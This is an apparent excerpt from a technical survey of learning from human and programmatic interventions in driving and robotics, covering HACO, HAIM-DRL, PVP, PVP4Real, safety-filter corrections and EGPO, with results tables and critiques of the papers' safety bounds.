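The main experiment used MetaDrive, the simulator in which PPL was later tested. The learner controlled steering, throttle and braking, and had to reach a destination while avoiding traffic, cones and warning triangles. A person watched with their hands on a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take over. Li and colleagues trained the learner on 50 road scenes and tested it without a supervisor on 50 others.

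Training lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes. The person controlled about 8,300 of those steps, and the takeover rate fell during training. The table compares HACO with methods trained on human data and with SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that received a task reward with a penalty for collisions. Safety violations are mainly collisions with vehicles or obstacles.

| Method | Steps of data | Violations during training | Test success | Violations per test drive |
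|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | — | — | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 0.64 | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.04 | 2.38 |
| Behavioural cloning | 36,000 | — | 0.01 | 1.00 |

HACO matched SAC's success rate with about one thirty-third of the data and one ninetieth of the training violations. Most of the reduction in violations came from the shorter training, because HACO still had about 1.0 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with about 2.8 for SAC. SAC's rate is an average over a million steps, and it probably drove much worse early in training, so this comparison may understate how many accidents the human driver prevented.

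After training, HACO was no safer than SAC. Both had more than four times as many violations per drive as the human, and their success rates were well below the human's. So HACO's advantage in this experiment was that it learned more quickly and safely.

HACO's lead over the imitation methods is less certain. Li and colleagues ran HACO three times and the reinforcement-learning methods five times, but IWR and HG-DAgger only once each. One person took part in each experiment, so the results don't show how much performance varies between supervisors. Peng and colleagues later measured a success rate of only 0.14 for HACO in the same simulator.

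Success fell to 0.40 when the driver took over rarely but kept control for long stretches. HACO assigns a cost only to the first step of each takeover, so this style produces fewer cost signals for the same number of human steps. LazyDAgger's longer takeovers, which reduce how often the person has to switch back and forth, may therefore work poorly with HACO. This result also comes from a single run, and the longer takeovers may have changed the training data in other ways.

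A smaller test used CARLA, another driving simulator, with a top-down image of the road as input. Li and colleagues trained HACO in one virtual town for 8,000 steps, which took ten minutes, and tested it in another. It completed 35% of its drives, the same as PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, did after 500,000 training steps. HACO had 11.8 violations per drive, compared with 80.8 for PPO. HACO can therefore learn from images and with far less data than PPO, but neither policy drove reliably.

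### The training-safety bound

The appendix gives an upper bound on the risk during training, when the driver can still take over. Let $V_{\pi_b}$ be the expected discounted number of unsafe steps under mixed control. The published bound is

$$V_{\pi_b}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\right].$$

- $\epsilon$ is the highest probability, in any state, that the driver's own action is unsafe.
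- $\kappa$ limits the amount of unsafe action that the driver fails to reject.
- $K'$ is the largest area of the action space that the driver tolerates in any state.

The proof starts with the risk if the driver controlled every step, which is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. It then adds the extra risk from the learner's actions that the driver allows. Such an action can be unsafe immediately, which $\kappa$ limits, or it can lead to a state in which the driver later makes a mistake. That later risk is at most $\gamma\epsilon K'/(1-\gamma)$. Takeover steps add no extra risk, because the driver is in control.

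Adding these parts gives a bound with $\epsilon$ in the last term, where the published result has $\epsilon^2$. The square appears in the final line of the proof, but no step justifies it. For example, suppose $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ are both 0.001, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the driver tolerates half of all actions, which gives $K'=2$ when steering and throttle each run from −1 to 1. The published bound is then about 0.22 unsafe steps, but the bound from the preceding line is about 20.

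The proof also assumes that the learner's probability density never exceeds 1, which is false for a policy that concentrates on a narrow range of actions. Despite these problems, the general point holds that training is safer when the driver acts safely and notices the learner's mistakes. But the number the formula gives is not reliable, and the formula doesn't apply to the learner driving alone. The 30 measured violations are better evidence of how safe the training was.

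### Inherited caution

Li and colleagues acknowledge that HACO's cars drive more conservatively than those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Drivers usually rescue a car by slowing it down, so the learner also tends to drive slowly and often yields at intersections.

HACO's losses can teach the car to slow down where there is no danger. Each time the driver takes over to brake, HACO raises the value of braking and lowers the value of the faster action the agent proposed. No task reward penalizes the time lost when the car later slows down unnecessarily, so only the driver can correct this, by taking over to speed up.

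The test returns are consistent with HACO having learned its pace from the human driver. The reward depends on speed as well as progress, and SAC averaged a return of 387, compared with 349 for HACO and 358 for the human. SAC and HACO had nearly the same success rate, so SAC's higher return may partly reflect faster driving. The human also scored below SAC despite completing almost every route.

The same tendency appears in related methods. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes one congested scene in which a policy trained from human control with a variant of PVP slowed down and waited for the surrounding vehicles. After further reinforcement learning, the car accelerated at a suitable moment and overtook them.

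### HAIM-DRL

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) extends HACO to account for the traffic behind the car. Sudden braking may keep the learner safe while forcing every following vehicle to slow down. The method keeps HACO's proxy value, entropy bonus and cosine cost, and adds a third value function for this disturbance.

To estimate the disturbance, the system predicts what the following vehicles would do if the learner repeated its action for a short time. The prediction uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its distance to the vehicle ahead and their relative speed. If $v$ is the current average speed of the following vehicles and $v'$ their predicted average, the cost is

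$$C^{\text{dist}}=1-e^{-(v'-v)}.$$

HAIM-DRL applies this cost only when the car's acceleration first passes a set threshold, so small adjustments aren't penalized. The printed formula doesn't match its stated purpose. It gives a cost of −1.72 when the following traffic slows by one unit, which would reward the disturbance, and 0.63 when the traffic speeds up by one unit. A cost that grows with any change in speed would need the absolute difference between $v'$ and $v$.

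Huang and colleagues ran HAIM-DRL and HACO three times each in MetaDrive, with one experienced driver supervising. HAIM-DRL succeeded in 85% of test drives and HACO in 83%, a difference well within the variation between runs. HAIM-DRL needed about 7,800 human steps, compared with 8,400 for HACO, and both had about 30 violations during training. In CARLA, the success rates were 38% for HAIM-DRL and 35% for HACO.

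The two methods differed more clearly in how their cars drove. In an episode the researchers chose as an illustration, HACO's car came to a complete stop three times and HAIM-DRL's only once, at a roundabout where it had to yield. HAIM-DRL also had a higher average speed. HACO's disturbance rate was 0.038. The paper gives HAIM-DRL's as 0.0023 in one table and 0.023 in another, and the second figure fits the training curves, which settle at around 0.02. The reduction is therefore probably about 40%, rather than the more than 90% implied by the first figure.

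Removing the third value function raised HAIM-DRL's disturbance rate to 0.035 but left its success rate at 85%. That function seems to make driving smoother without helping the car reach its destination more often. It also relies on a traffic model for information that the driver's takeovers did not supply.

Huang and colleagues repeated HACO's other ablations and again found that the car drove at the boundary when takeovers had no cost and stood still when the cost was constant. Their figures are very close to HACO's. With rare, long takeovers, for example, both papers report a success rate of 0.397, and the average returns are 219 and 220. Such close agreement is surprising for single runs with a human driver, so these results add little independent support to HACO's ablations.

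## Proxy value propagation

Peng and colleagues presented proxy value propagation (PVP) at NeurIPS 2023. PVP gives the Q-values fixed targets of +1 for the takeover action and −1 for the rejected proposal, whereas HACO's comparison term sets no limit on how far apart the two values grow. PVP also drops HACO's entropy bonus and takeover cost, which leaves a single value function. The changes address faults that Peng and colleagues had seen in HACO-trained cars, which drove jerkily, forgot skills they had learned and failed to pick up rare but crucial manoeuvres.

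### Two buffers and one loss

PVP's novice buffer $B_n$ holds the learner's unassisted steps, and its human buffer $B_h$ holds the takeover steps, each with both the learner's action and the human's. In the driving tasks, the system updates its networks once after every step, so the learner changes while the person is still supervising it.

Each update fits the labels on the human buffer,

$$J^{\text{PV}} = \mathbb{E}_{B_h}\Big[\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2\Big],$$

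and adds a temporal-difference loss, without any reward, on the executed actions in both buffers:

$$J^{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}_{B_h\cup B_n}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\hat Q$ is a slowly changing copy of the Q-network, which keeps the targets steady. PVP then adjusts the learner's policy towards the action with the highest Q-value. A step without a takeover has no label, so its value comes entirely from later steps.

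Expanding the squares shows how the label loss relates to HACO's:

$$(Q_h-1)^2+(Q_n+1)^2 = 2\,(Q_n-Q_h)+Q_h^2+Q_n^2+2 .$$

The first part is twice the comparison term that HACO took from conservative Q-learning. The squares penalise large values, and the constant has no effect on training. In the bend, HACO's comparison term would favour values of 10 and −10, but these give PVP a label loss of 162. The label loss is lowest, at 0, when the values are 1 and −1. Peng and colleagues argue that the penalty is needed because, with no task reward, nothing else sets the scale of the values.

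The penalty applies only to the two logged actions. Suppose the network fits a straight line through their labels, which are 1 at a steering value of −0.6 and −1 at 0.6. The line gives full left a value of 1.67, so a policy that maximises the Q-value would steer further left than the driver did, much as a learner trained only on preference pairs would. PVP can correct this because training continues under supervision, and full left gets a label of −1 if the driver objects to it.

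### Why −1 is a label and not a reward

Temporal-difference learning can't use a reward of −1 for the rejected proposal, because the proposed action was never executed and has no next state. A value label of −1 avoids this because the loss $(Q(s,a_n)+1)^2$ needs only the state and the proposal.

PVP's labels also keep the value of a takeover action from exceeding 1, however long the takeover lasts, because that value settles between the action's label of 1 and the discounted value of the next state. Rewards of +1 would instead add up over the takeover's steps.

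### A takeover at the end of a chain

A chain of three states shows what the values converge to. The driver lets the learner act in $s_0$ and $s_1$, then takes over at $s_2$. Suppose the state after $s_2$ has a value of 0, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the two losses have equal weight.

| Action | Loss that acts on it | Settled value |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover action at $s_2$ | $(Q-1)^2+(Q-0)^2$ | 0.5 |
| Rejected proposal at $s_2$ | $(Q+1)^2$ | −1 |
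| Learner's action at $s_1$ | $(Q-0.99\times0.5)^2$ | 0.495 |
| Learner's action at $s_0$ | $(Q-0.99\times0.495)^2$ | 0.490 |

The value of the takeover action settles halfway between its label and its temporal-difference target. Doubling the label's weight would raise this value to 0.67. A longer takeover also raises the values. If the driver keeps control for three steps, the values settle at 0.87 for the first takeover action and 0.86 for the learner's action at $s_1$.

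Peng and colleagues do not work through such a chain, but their loss implies that the −1 does not propagate to earlier states. The target for $s_1$ uses the best value available at $s_2$, which is 0.5, so the learner is taught what to do at $s_2$ but not to avoid reaching it. At $s_1$, it would rate the action that leads to $s_2$ above one that leads to a state with a value of 0 and no takeover. In the bend, arriving too fast and swerving could score higher than slowing down early, unless the driver had also demonstrated slowing down. Some later methods add a second value function so that the negative signal from a takeover reaches earlier steps.

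With continuous actions, however, the −1 can temporarily reach $s_1$, because PVP then builds on TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses the policy's own action in place of the maximum. While the learner would still steer hard right at $s_2$, the −1 reaches $s_1$ as −0.99. Once the learner adopts the driver's action, the values approach those in the table.

HACO needed a takeover cost to stop its cars from provoking takeovers, yet agents trained with PVP learned to drive without one. The cap on values may explain the difference, but Peng and colleagues did not test this.

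### Balanced sampling and a steady learner

Takeovers become rarer as the learner improves, so a random sample of all steps would contain fewer of them over time. Peng and colleagues noticed the problem when cars sometimes failed to pull away at the start of an episode, even though the person had demonstrated it several times. Pulling away takes only a few steps, and steps from the learner's own driving far outnumbered them in the data. PVP therefore draws half of every training batch from each buffer, as IWR does.

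The learner is also deterministic, so it always proposes the same action in a given state, whereas HACO's learner samples its actions from a distribution. People who supervised stochastic learners told the researchers that the noisy actions were tiring to watch and correct.

### Results in simulated driving

In the main experiment, a person used a keyboard to supervise the learner in MetaDrive. Training took 40,000 steps, or about an hour, and the person drove for 14,600 of them, about 24 minutes at ten steps per second. TD3 trained with a task reward and no human help.

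| Method | Human steps | Total steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 30,000 | — | 39 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 0.857 |
| PVP with task reward | 12,800 | 40,000 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.755 |
| PVP without temporal-difference learning | 13,500 | 40,500 | 70 | 1.28 | 0.220 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 1.46 | 0.465 |
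| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 1.65 | 0.139 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 0.045 |
| TD3 | — | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

PVP's success rate had a standard deviation of 0.04 over repeated runs. The other methods with human supervision, including the two PVP variants, were each run once. Every figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates. PVP's lead over IWR is too large to dismiss easily, but the order of the weaker methods is much less certain, especially since HACO scored 0.83 in its own paper.

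Removing temporal-difference learning greatly reduced success, to 0.220, although the person gave almost as much help. Without it, the Q-network learns only from takeover states and extrapolates its values elsewhere.

PVP had more crashes during training than IWR or HG-DAgger, but its learner drove for much longer. If all the crashes happened under the learner's control, PVP had about 3 crashes per 1,000 learner steps, compared with 5.7 for IWR and 4.7 for HG-DAgger.

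The finished PVP policy crashed about twice as often per drive as TD3 or the human driver. A drive counts as successful if the car reaches its destination, even if it hits something on the way. In tests with other controls, PVP with a gamepad needed only 7,400 human steps and reached a success rate of 0.920, but it averaged 1.31 crashes per drive. With a steering wheel, its success rate was 0.808 and it averaged 1.54 crashes.

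HACO depended more on the device. Its success rate was 0.355 with the wheel and 0 with the gamepad. Peng and colleagues explain that people tend to push a gamepad's stick to its limits, and HACO's loss keeps raising the values of those extreme actions. This explanation fits a test on a straight road in CARLA, where HACO's steering drifted and became unstable as training went on, while PVP's car kept to its lane.

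### Other tasks and the user study

In CARLA, the learner saw a top-down image of the road. Peng and colleagues trained and tested it in the same virtual town. After 24,000 steps, with the person in control for 6,600 of them, PVP completed 73% of its drives. IWR completed 60%, HG-DAgger 47% and HACO 40%, again in single runs. TD3 completed none after a million steps.

In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned to drive in 16 minutes. It used 20,000 steps. The person controlled 1,200 of them, or about 40 seconds of driving in game time. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to perform similarly. The test covered only one scene that the learner hadn't seen in training.

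MiniGrid is a puzzle with a fixed list of actions in which the learner must find and open a door. PVP solved it, but DQN, the reinforcement-learning algorithm PVP builds on there, did not. This was the only task in which the person saw each proposed action before it ran and could approve or replace it, so a takeover there is an objection to the proposed action. In the driving tasks, the −1 label rests on the assumption that the person objected to the latest proposed action and not to the preceding few seconds of driving.

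Five college students rated the methods from 1 to 5, trying them in random order. A higher stress score means less stress.

| Question | HG-DAgger | IWR | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the learner do what you intend? | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Does it learn fast and perform well? | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Is training it free of stress? | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

PVP scored clearly higher than HACO on every question. Its advantage over IWR on stress is too small to be reliable with five participants. IWR's good score shows that a learner can be comfortable to supervise without learning especially well.

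### What the ablations support

Peng and colleagues tested variants of PVP in CARLA, with one run for each variant.

| Version | Human steps | Route completed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PVP | 6,600 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| With a task reward | 4,400 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Without the novice buffer | 4,200 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Without balanced sampling | 2,800 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| With the conservative Q-learning loss | 8,000 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
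| With a random learner | 12,300 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Every change lowered success, but the amount of human help varied more than fourfold. The version without balanced sampling had less than half as many human steps as the full method, so its low score may partly reflect a shortage of data. A shortage of data doesn't explain the result for the conservative Q-learning loss, which performed worse with more help. Its values grew much larger than PVP's, and the values of executed and proposed actions were hard to tell apart.

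The evidence for a deterministic learner is mixed. The random version of PVP needed the most human steps and performed worst, and its supervisors reported frequent swerving that made sudden turns hard to catch. But Peng and colleagues built that version on a different algorithm, SAC, which may have contributed. Making HACO deterministic lowered its success rate from 0.40 to 0.20, so determinism may help only in combination with other parts of PVP.

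Adding a task reward did not help in either simulator. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. Another explanation, from *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, is that mismatches between rewards and proxy values make training unstable. In MetaDrive, the reward includes points for each metre of progress and 10 points for arrival, while the proxy value labels stay at 1 and −1, so the two could pull the same Q-value towards very different levels.

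### Imperfect supervisors

PVP assumes that the person always demonstrates the desired action. It gives +1 to clumsy and good takeovers alike, so it would have given the wrong sign to many of the corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded.

The PVP paper states that poor human behaviour damages learning and refers to an appendix for support. The appendix contains no experiment with poor supervisors. It proves a bound on the discounted number of undesired actions during training, while the person is still present:

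$$S_{\pi_b}\le\frac{\kappa+\epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\kappa$ limits how often the learner does something undesired and the person fails to step in, $\epsilon$ limits the person's own error rate, and $\psi$ is the takeover rate. If $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.01, $\psi$ is 0.37 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the bound is 1.37.

The paper assumes a limit on the person's error rate averaged over all states, but the product $\epsilon\psi$ in the proof is valid only if the person also makes no more errors during takeovers than elsewhere. Takeovers tend to happen in difficult states, where people may well make more errors. Without this extra assumption, $\epsilon\psi$ becomes $\epsilon$ and the bound in the example rises to 2. Neither version of the bound describes how the learner will behave alone or how much bad labels harm it.

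Peng and colleagues propose adding a cost to the training environment to penalise bad demonstrations. This would make PVP less independent of hand-designed signals.

### PVP on mobile robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, moved the method to physical robots. Their version, PVP4Real, keeps the labels, the two buffers and the reward-free updates, and adds behavioural cloning to the policy's loss:

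$$J(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{B_h}\big[\log\pi(a_h\mid s)\big].$$

The first term moves the policy towards actions with high proxy values, and the second moves it towards the person's action in takeover states. In the bend, the second term would counteract the policy's tendency to steer harder than the driver.

The researchers first compared the methods in MetaDrive, with eight runs each and a trained policy as the intervener. This expert completed about 80% of its drives when driving alone, and it took over whenever the learner's action had a probability below 0.05 under the expert's policy. PVP4Real completed more drives than HACO and EIL with less expert help, and it needed fewer expert steps than PVP. The experiment therefore supports the cloning term mainly as a way to reduce the intervener's work.

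In the physical tests, a four-wheeled delivery robot learned to travel along a corridor using colour and depth images. It also learned to follow a person at a distance of about four metres, as did a four-legged Unitree Go2. Each policy trained from scratch for 2,000 steps, which took about seven minutes of supervision and no more than 15 minutes including overheads. The comparison policy learned by ordinary behaviour cloning from about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

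| Task | Cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, no obstacles | 25% | 100% |
| Corridor, fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor, moving person | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor, emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Delivery robot, person stops suddenly | 45% | 85% |
| Go2, person turns sharply | 0% | 100% |

At the sharp turn, which did not occur in training, the cloned policy lost sight of the person and could not recover. PVP4Real used the last few frames to infer which way the person had gone. In the corridor, the cloned policy often got stuck facing a wall.

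These results show that labels from takeovers can train a real robot quickly, even from images. They don't show how much the proxy values contribute. PVP4Real also benefits from collecting human actions in states the learner has reached, as HG-DAgger does, but the researchers tested neither HG-DAgger nor the original PVP on the robots.

### Later uses of proxy values

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* replaces each Q-value with a bell curve whose mean estimates the value and whose width represents uncertainty. Its D-PVP method still labels the two actions +1 and −1. In the chain, the takeover action has one target of 1 and another of 0, so its curve would settle at a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.5, ignoring the method's entropy bonus. This width reflects the conflict between the targets, which a single Q-value would not show.

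In three MetaDrive runs with 15,000 human steps, D-PVP succeeded in 83% of test drives and PVP in 81%, a difference well within the variation between runs. D-PVP's learner samples its actions from a distribution, so randomness does not by itself make this kind of method fail. D-PVP also averaged 0.31 crashes per drive, against 0.90 for PVP. But PVP's crash figure and its standard deviation exactly match those in the original PVP paper, while its success rate differs. The researchers may have reused the old crash figure, which would weaken the comparison.

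Cai and colleagues also train their gate with a temporal-difference loss alongside the labels. This loss extends the gate's predictions to states where nobody has intervened yet.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (PPL) drops proxy values. It argues that methods such as PVP penalise bad actions only at the current state, so the person may have to correct the same mistake again a few steps later. PVP's temporal-difference loss spreads the value of the takeover action to earlier steps, but it doesn't penalise the rejected action in the states the learner would have reached next. PPL predicts those states and applies the rejection there too.

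### What the rule converges to

The PVP paper does not prove that training converges, but the loss determines what a converged solution would look like. In takeover states, the driver's action has a high value and the rejected proposal has a value of −1, so the learner outputs something close to the driver's action. A step without a takeover has the discounted value of the best action that follows it. The values of these steps are therefore highest just before a takeover and fall towards 0 on routes that never lead to one. As a result, the learner heads towards takeover states when it is not already in one.

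Reaching the destination has no value of its own, and wasting time lowers value only slightly. If driving on is worth 0.5, waiting for one step first is worth 0.495, a difference that errors in the Q-network could easily hide. The agent therefore has to learn to keep moving mostly from the driver's takeovers.

PVP can handle some disagreement between drivers. In the earlier example of the stopped car, both swerves are labeled +1 and a proposal to drive straight on is labeled −1, so the learner can choose either swerve instead of averaging the two. The cloning term in PVP4Real could bring some of that averaging back.

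Labels conflict when the learner proposes one driver's choice and another driver overrules it. If passing on the left gets +1 half the time and −1 the other half, its labels average 0, and if the same happens on the right, the labels provide no basis for choosing between them. In metadriverse's *pvp*, the public code for the method, the developers recommend consistent demonstrations for this kind of task. When they train the MiniGrid learner, they always move around the room counterclockwise until they reach the door. The learner has no memory and sees only the squares near it, so the demonstrator needs to take the same action whenever the view is the same.

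Such a learner's performance also depends on what the driver objects to. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies supervisors who can only stop the robot. If the supervisor objects to every action except the best one, only the best policy avoids objections, but if the supervisor objects only to one bad action in one state, many policies avoid them, including useless ones. In one example, the supervisor stops a simulated spacecraft from descending too fast near the ground, and a learner trained only to avoid interventions never lands.

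PVP has more information to learn from, because its supervisor also demonstrates what to do. If a driver took over and landed the craft, PVP would give value to the landing and to the steps before it. But if the driver only slowed the descent and then handed back control, the landing would have no label. Hovering and landing could then both have values near 0, and PVP's loss would do little to favor landing.

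## Learning from the corrections of a shield or another policy

Most shields, which recent papers call safety filters, prevent accidents and leave the task to the learner. Their corrections therefore teach little about the task, just as a supervisor who only slows a spacecraft's descent teaches the learner little about landing.

In other respects, a program is easier to learn from than a person. It checks each proposed action before the action is executed, so a takeover responds to that action rather than to the preceding few seconds of driving. It doesn't get tired or distracted. It can also label any state on request, including steps where it didn't intervene, so the labels that DAgger's guarantee requires are easy to collect.

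But those labels cover only what the designers built the program to check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield for the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and may let in two litres a second, so the shield stops the learner from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The learner's task is to save energy, and nobody knows in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. A learner that copied every correction would keep the tank from overflowing but would not find out which water level uses the least energy. Steps where the shield does not intervene don't help either, because they show only that an action was safe.

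### Three kinds of correction

Some filters execute the safe action nearest to the proposed one, called its projection. Others switch to a fixed backup, such as braking. An intervener can also be a policy already trained to do the task.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, use a common form of projection. Let $h(s)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, and $\dot h$ its rate of change. The filter solves

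$$\min_{\tilde a}\ \tfrac12\|\tilde a-a_n\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,\tilde a)+\alpha(h(s))\ge 0 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that sets how fast the margin may shrink. Take a robot whose action is its speed towards an obstacle, with $\alpha(h)=0.5h$. At a distance of 1 metre, the constraint allows up to 0.5 metres per second. A proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.5, and a proposal of 0.3 runs unchanged.

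The three corrections have very different effects when used as training labels. Suppose the learner proposes a throttle of 0.9 as the car approaches the bend, where 0.5 is the highest safe value and −1 is full braking. A trained driving policy would use 0.3. Each round of imitation moves the learner's throttle halfway to the stored label.

| Correction | Label | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
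|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Backup | −1 | −0.05 | −0.53 | −0.76 |
| Expert policy | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Training on the projected label teaches the learner where the limit lies and changes its behaviour no more than safety requires. However, the throttle approaches 0.5 from the unsafe side and never reaches it. A filter with a margin avoids this. For example, with a label of 0.45, the throttle drops below 0.5 in the fourth round.

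The backup label moves the throttle in the right direction but much too far. If training used only fresh corrections, the throttle would stop changing at −0.05, because the filter does not replace safe actions. With stored labels, it continues towards full braking, and the car learns to stop before a bend that it could have driven through. Such a label teaches an emergency response, which is right only when no gentler action is safe. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues substitutes an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance, so its label may not even be a sensible emergency response. They suggest that the learner instead submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one.

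The expert's 0.3 is the only one of the three labels that reflects the task. A policy trained on it learns to take the bend as the expert does, including any faults. An expert that labels every step would also relabel a safe throttle of 0.45 as 0.3.

Projected labels depend on the proposal as well as the state. If a car is stopped ahead, a proposal to steer slightly left may be projected to a pass on the left, and a proposal to steer slightly right to a pass on the right. Training with squared error then averages these labels, as it does when drivers disagree. The average is guaranteed to be safe if the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that any average of two safe actions is also safe.

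One filter can also produce several kinds of correction. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the nearest action that it can certify as safe and uses a learned backup if it finds none. Anyone who trains on a log of these corrections needs to know which kind was used at each step.

### Regression towards projected actions

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, use projections to train a policy that will later run without a filter. Each round takes one ordinary cloning step towards the demonstrations, followed by a block of safety steps that reduce

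$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\pi(s_i)-\Pi(\pi(s_i))\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\Pi$ is the filter's projection and $N$ the number of training states. The loss is zero wherever the policy's own action is already safe.

It would be simpler to add this loss to the cloning loss, but the sum settles on a compromise outside the limit. If the demonstrated throttle is 0.9 and the safety loss has weight $\lambda$, the sum is lowest at

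$$\frac{0.9+0.5\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is 0.6 for a weight of 3 and 0.54 for a weight of 10. With separate steps, the error that remains depends on the number of safety steps. If every step goes halfway to its target, the throttle settles at 0.63 with one safety step per round and 0.53 with three. Cao and Borrelli increase the number with the logarithm of the round number, which in theory drives the violation to zero.

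Their guarantee covers only the states in the training data. It also requires each update to move the actions mostly in the intended direction. That isn't automatic, because one network produces the actions for all states, and correcting one of them disturbs the others. Let $\kappa$ be the relative size of this disturbance in a cloning step, $\kappa_S$ its size in a safety step, and $d_\star$ the distance from the demonstrations to the nearest safe actions. If the algorithm recomputes the projections before every safety step and $\kappa+\kappa_S<1$, the policy ends up within

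$$\frac{\kappa+\kappa_S}{1-\kappa-\kappa_S}\,d_\star$$

of the best safe fit to the demonstrations. With exact cloning steps, a $\kappa_S$ of 0.2 and demonstrations 0.4 beyond the limit, that distance is 0.1. If the projections stay fixed during a block, the guarantee holds only if the network can reproduce them exactly.

The main test was a simulated car race, with a planning program as the expert. The filter looked for the action closest to the proposed one that would still let the car brake and steer back to the centre of the track. It kept a margin of 2 centimetres from the edge. All the learned policies in the table drove without a filter.

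| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Mean lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.17 s |
| Expert with filter | 0% | 5.22 s |
| Clone of the expert | 15.3% | 5.14 s |
| Clone of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.19 s |
| Combined loss, best weight | 5.8% | 5.14 s |
| Separate safety steps | 1.0% | 5.14 s |

The clone of the filtered expert still broke the limits in one episode out of 15, even though the labels it copied were always safe. Ordinary cloning penalizes an error towards the edge of the track the same as an equal error away from it, so small mistakes near the limit often become violations. The separate safety steps act only on errors that cross the limit. These steps have to be large enough, since 12.7% of episodes had a violation with smaller step sizes.

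The theory doesn't explain the result in the table, because its conditions didn't hold in the race. The filter corrected only about 7% of the states used in the safety steps, and at least 88% of the squared change in the policy's output fell on states that needed no correction. Cao and Borrelli attribute the gain to the data. The learner collected its own data as in DAgger, and the safety steps changed where it drove early in training. Plain cloning on the final dataset from a run with safety steps led to violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% on the dataset from an ordinary run. So a filter helps partly by giving the learner better states to learn from, and a team that applies projected labels to an old, fixed log may see much less benefit.

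### A trained expert as intervener

Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), the predecessor of HACO, uses a driving policy that Peng and colleagues had already trained with a task reward. The expert's own probabilities serve as the gate:

$$I(s,a_n)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \pi_h(a_n\mid s)<\eta .$$

With a threshold $\eta$ of 0.05, the expert takes over if the learner chooses a hard right that the expert would choose with a probability of only 0.03. This gate is more permissive than one that requires agreement, since it allows any action the expert might plausibly take. It still limits what the learner can try, and performance fell as the threshold rose above 0.05.

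A programmed gate also simplifies the analysis of training safety. HACO's bound relies on an assumed limit on how much unsafe action the driver overlooks, whereas in EGPO that limit follows from the expert's error rate. If the expert acts unsafely with probability at most $\epsilon$, the unsafe actions that pass the gate occupy an area of at most $\epsilon/\eta$ in the action space, which is 0.02 when $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\eta = 0.05$.

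EGPO trains Q-values on the task reward and adds a comparison term like HACO's, rather than copying the expert's action directly. Its term lowers the value of an action newly sampled from the current learner, whereas HACO's lowers the value of the logged proposal. EGPO limits takeovers with a penalty that rises when there are too many and falls when there are few.

The table shows test results in MetaDrive, where the learner drove alone. EGPO trained for about 200,000 steps, while the other methods learned from 250,000 steps of expert data.

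| Method | Success | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 72% | 0.24 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| Behavioural cloning | 57% | 0.13 |

The cloned car had the fewest collisions partly because it drove at 15 kilometres per hour, compared with 28 for EGPO. EGPO matched the expert's success rate with fewer than half as many collisions.

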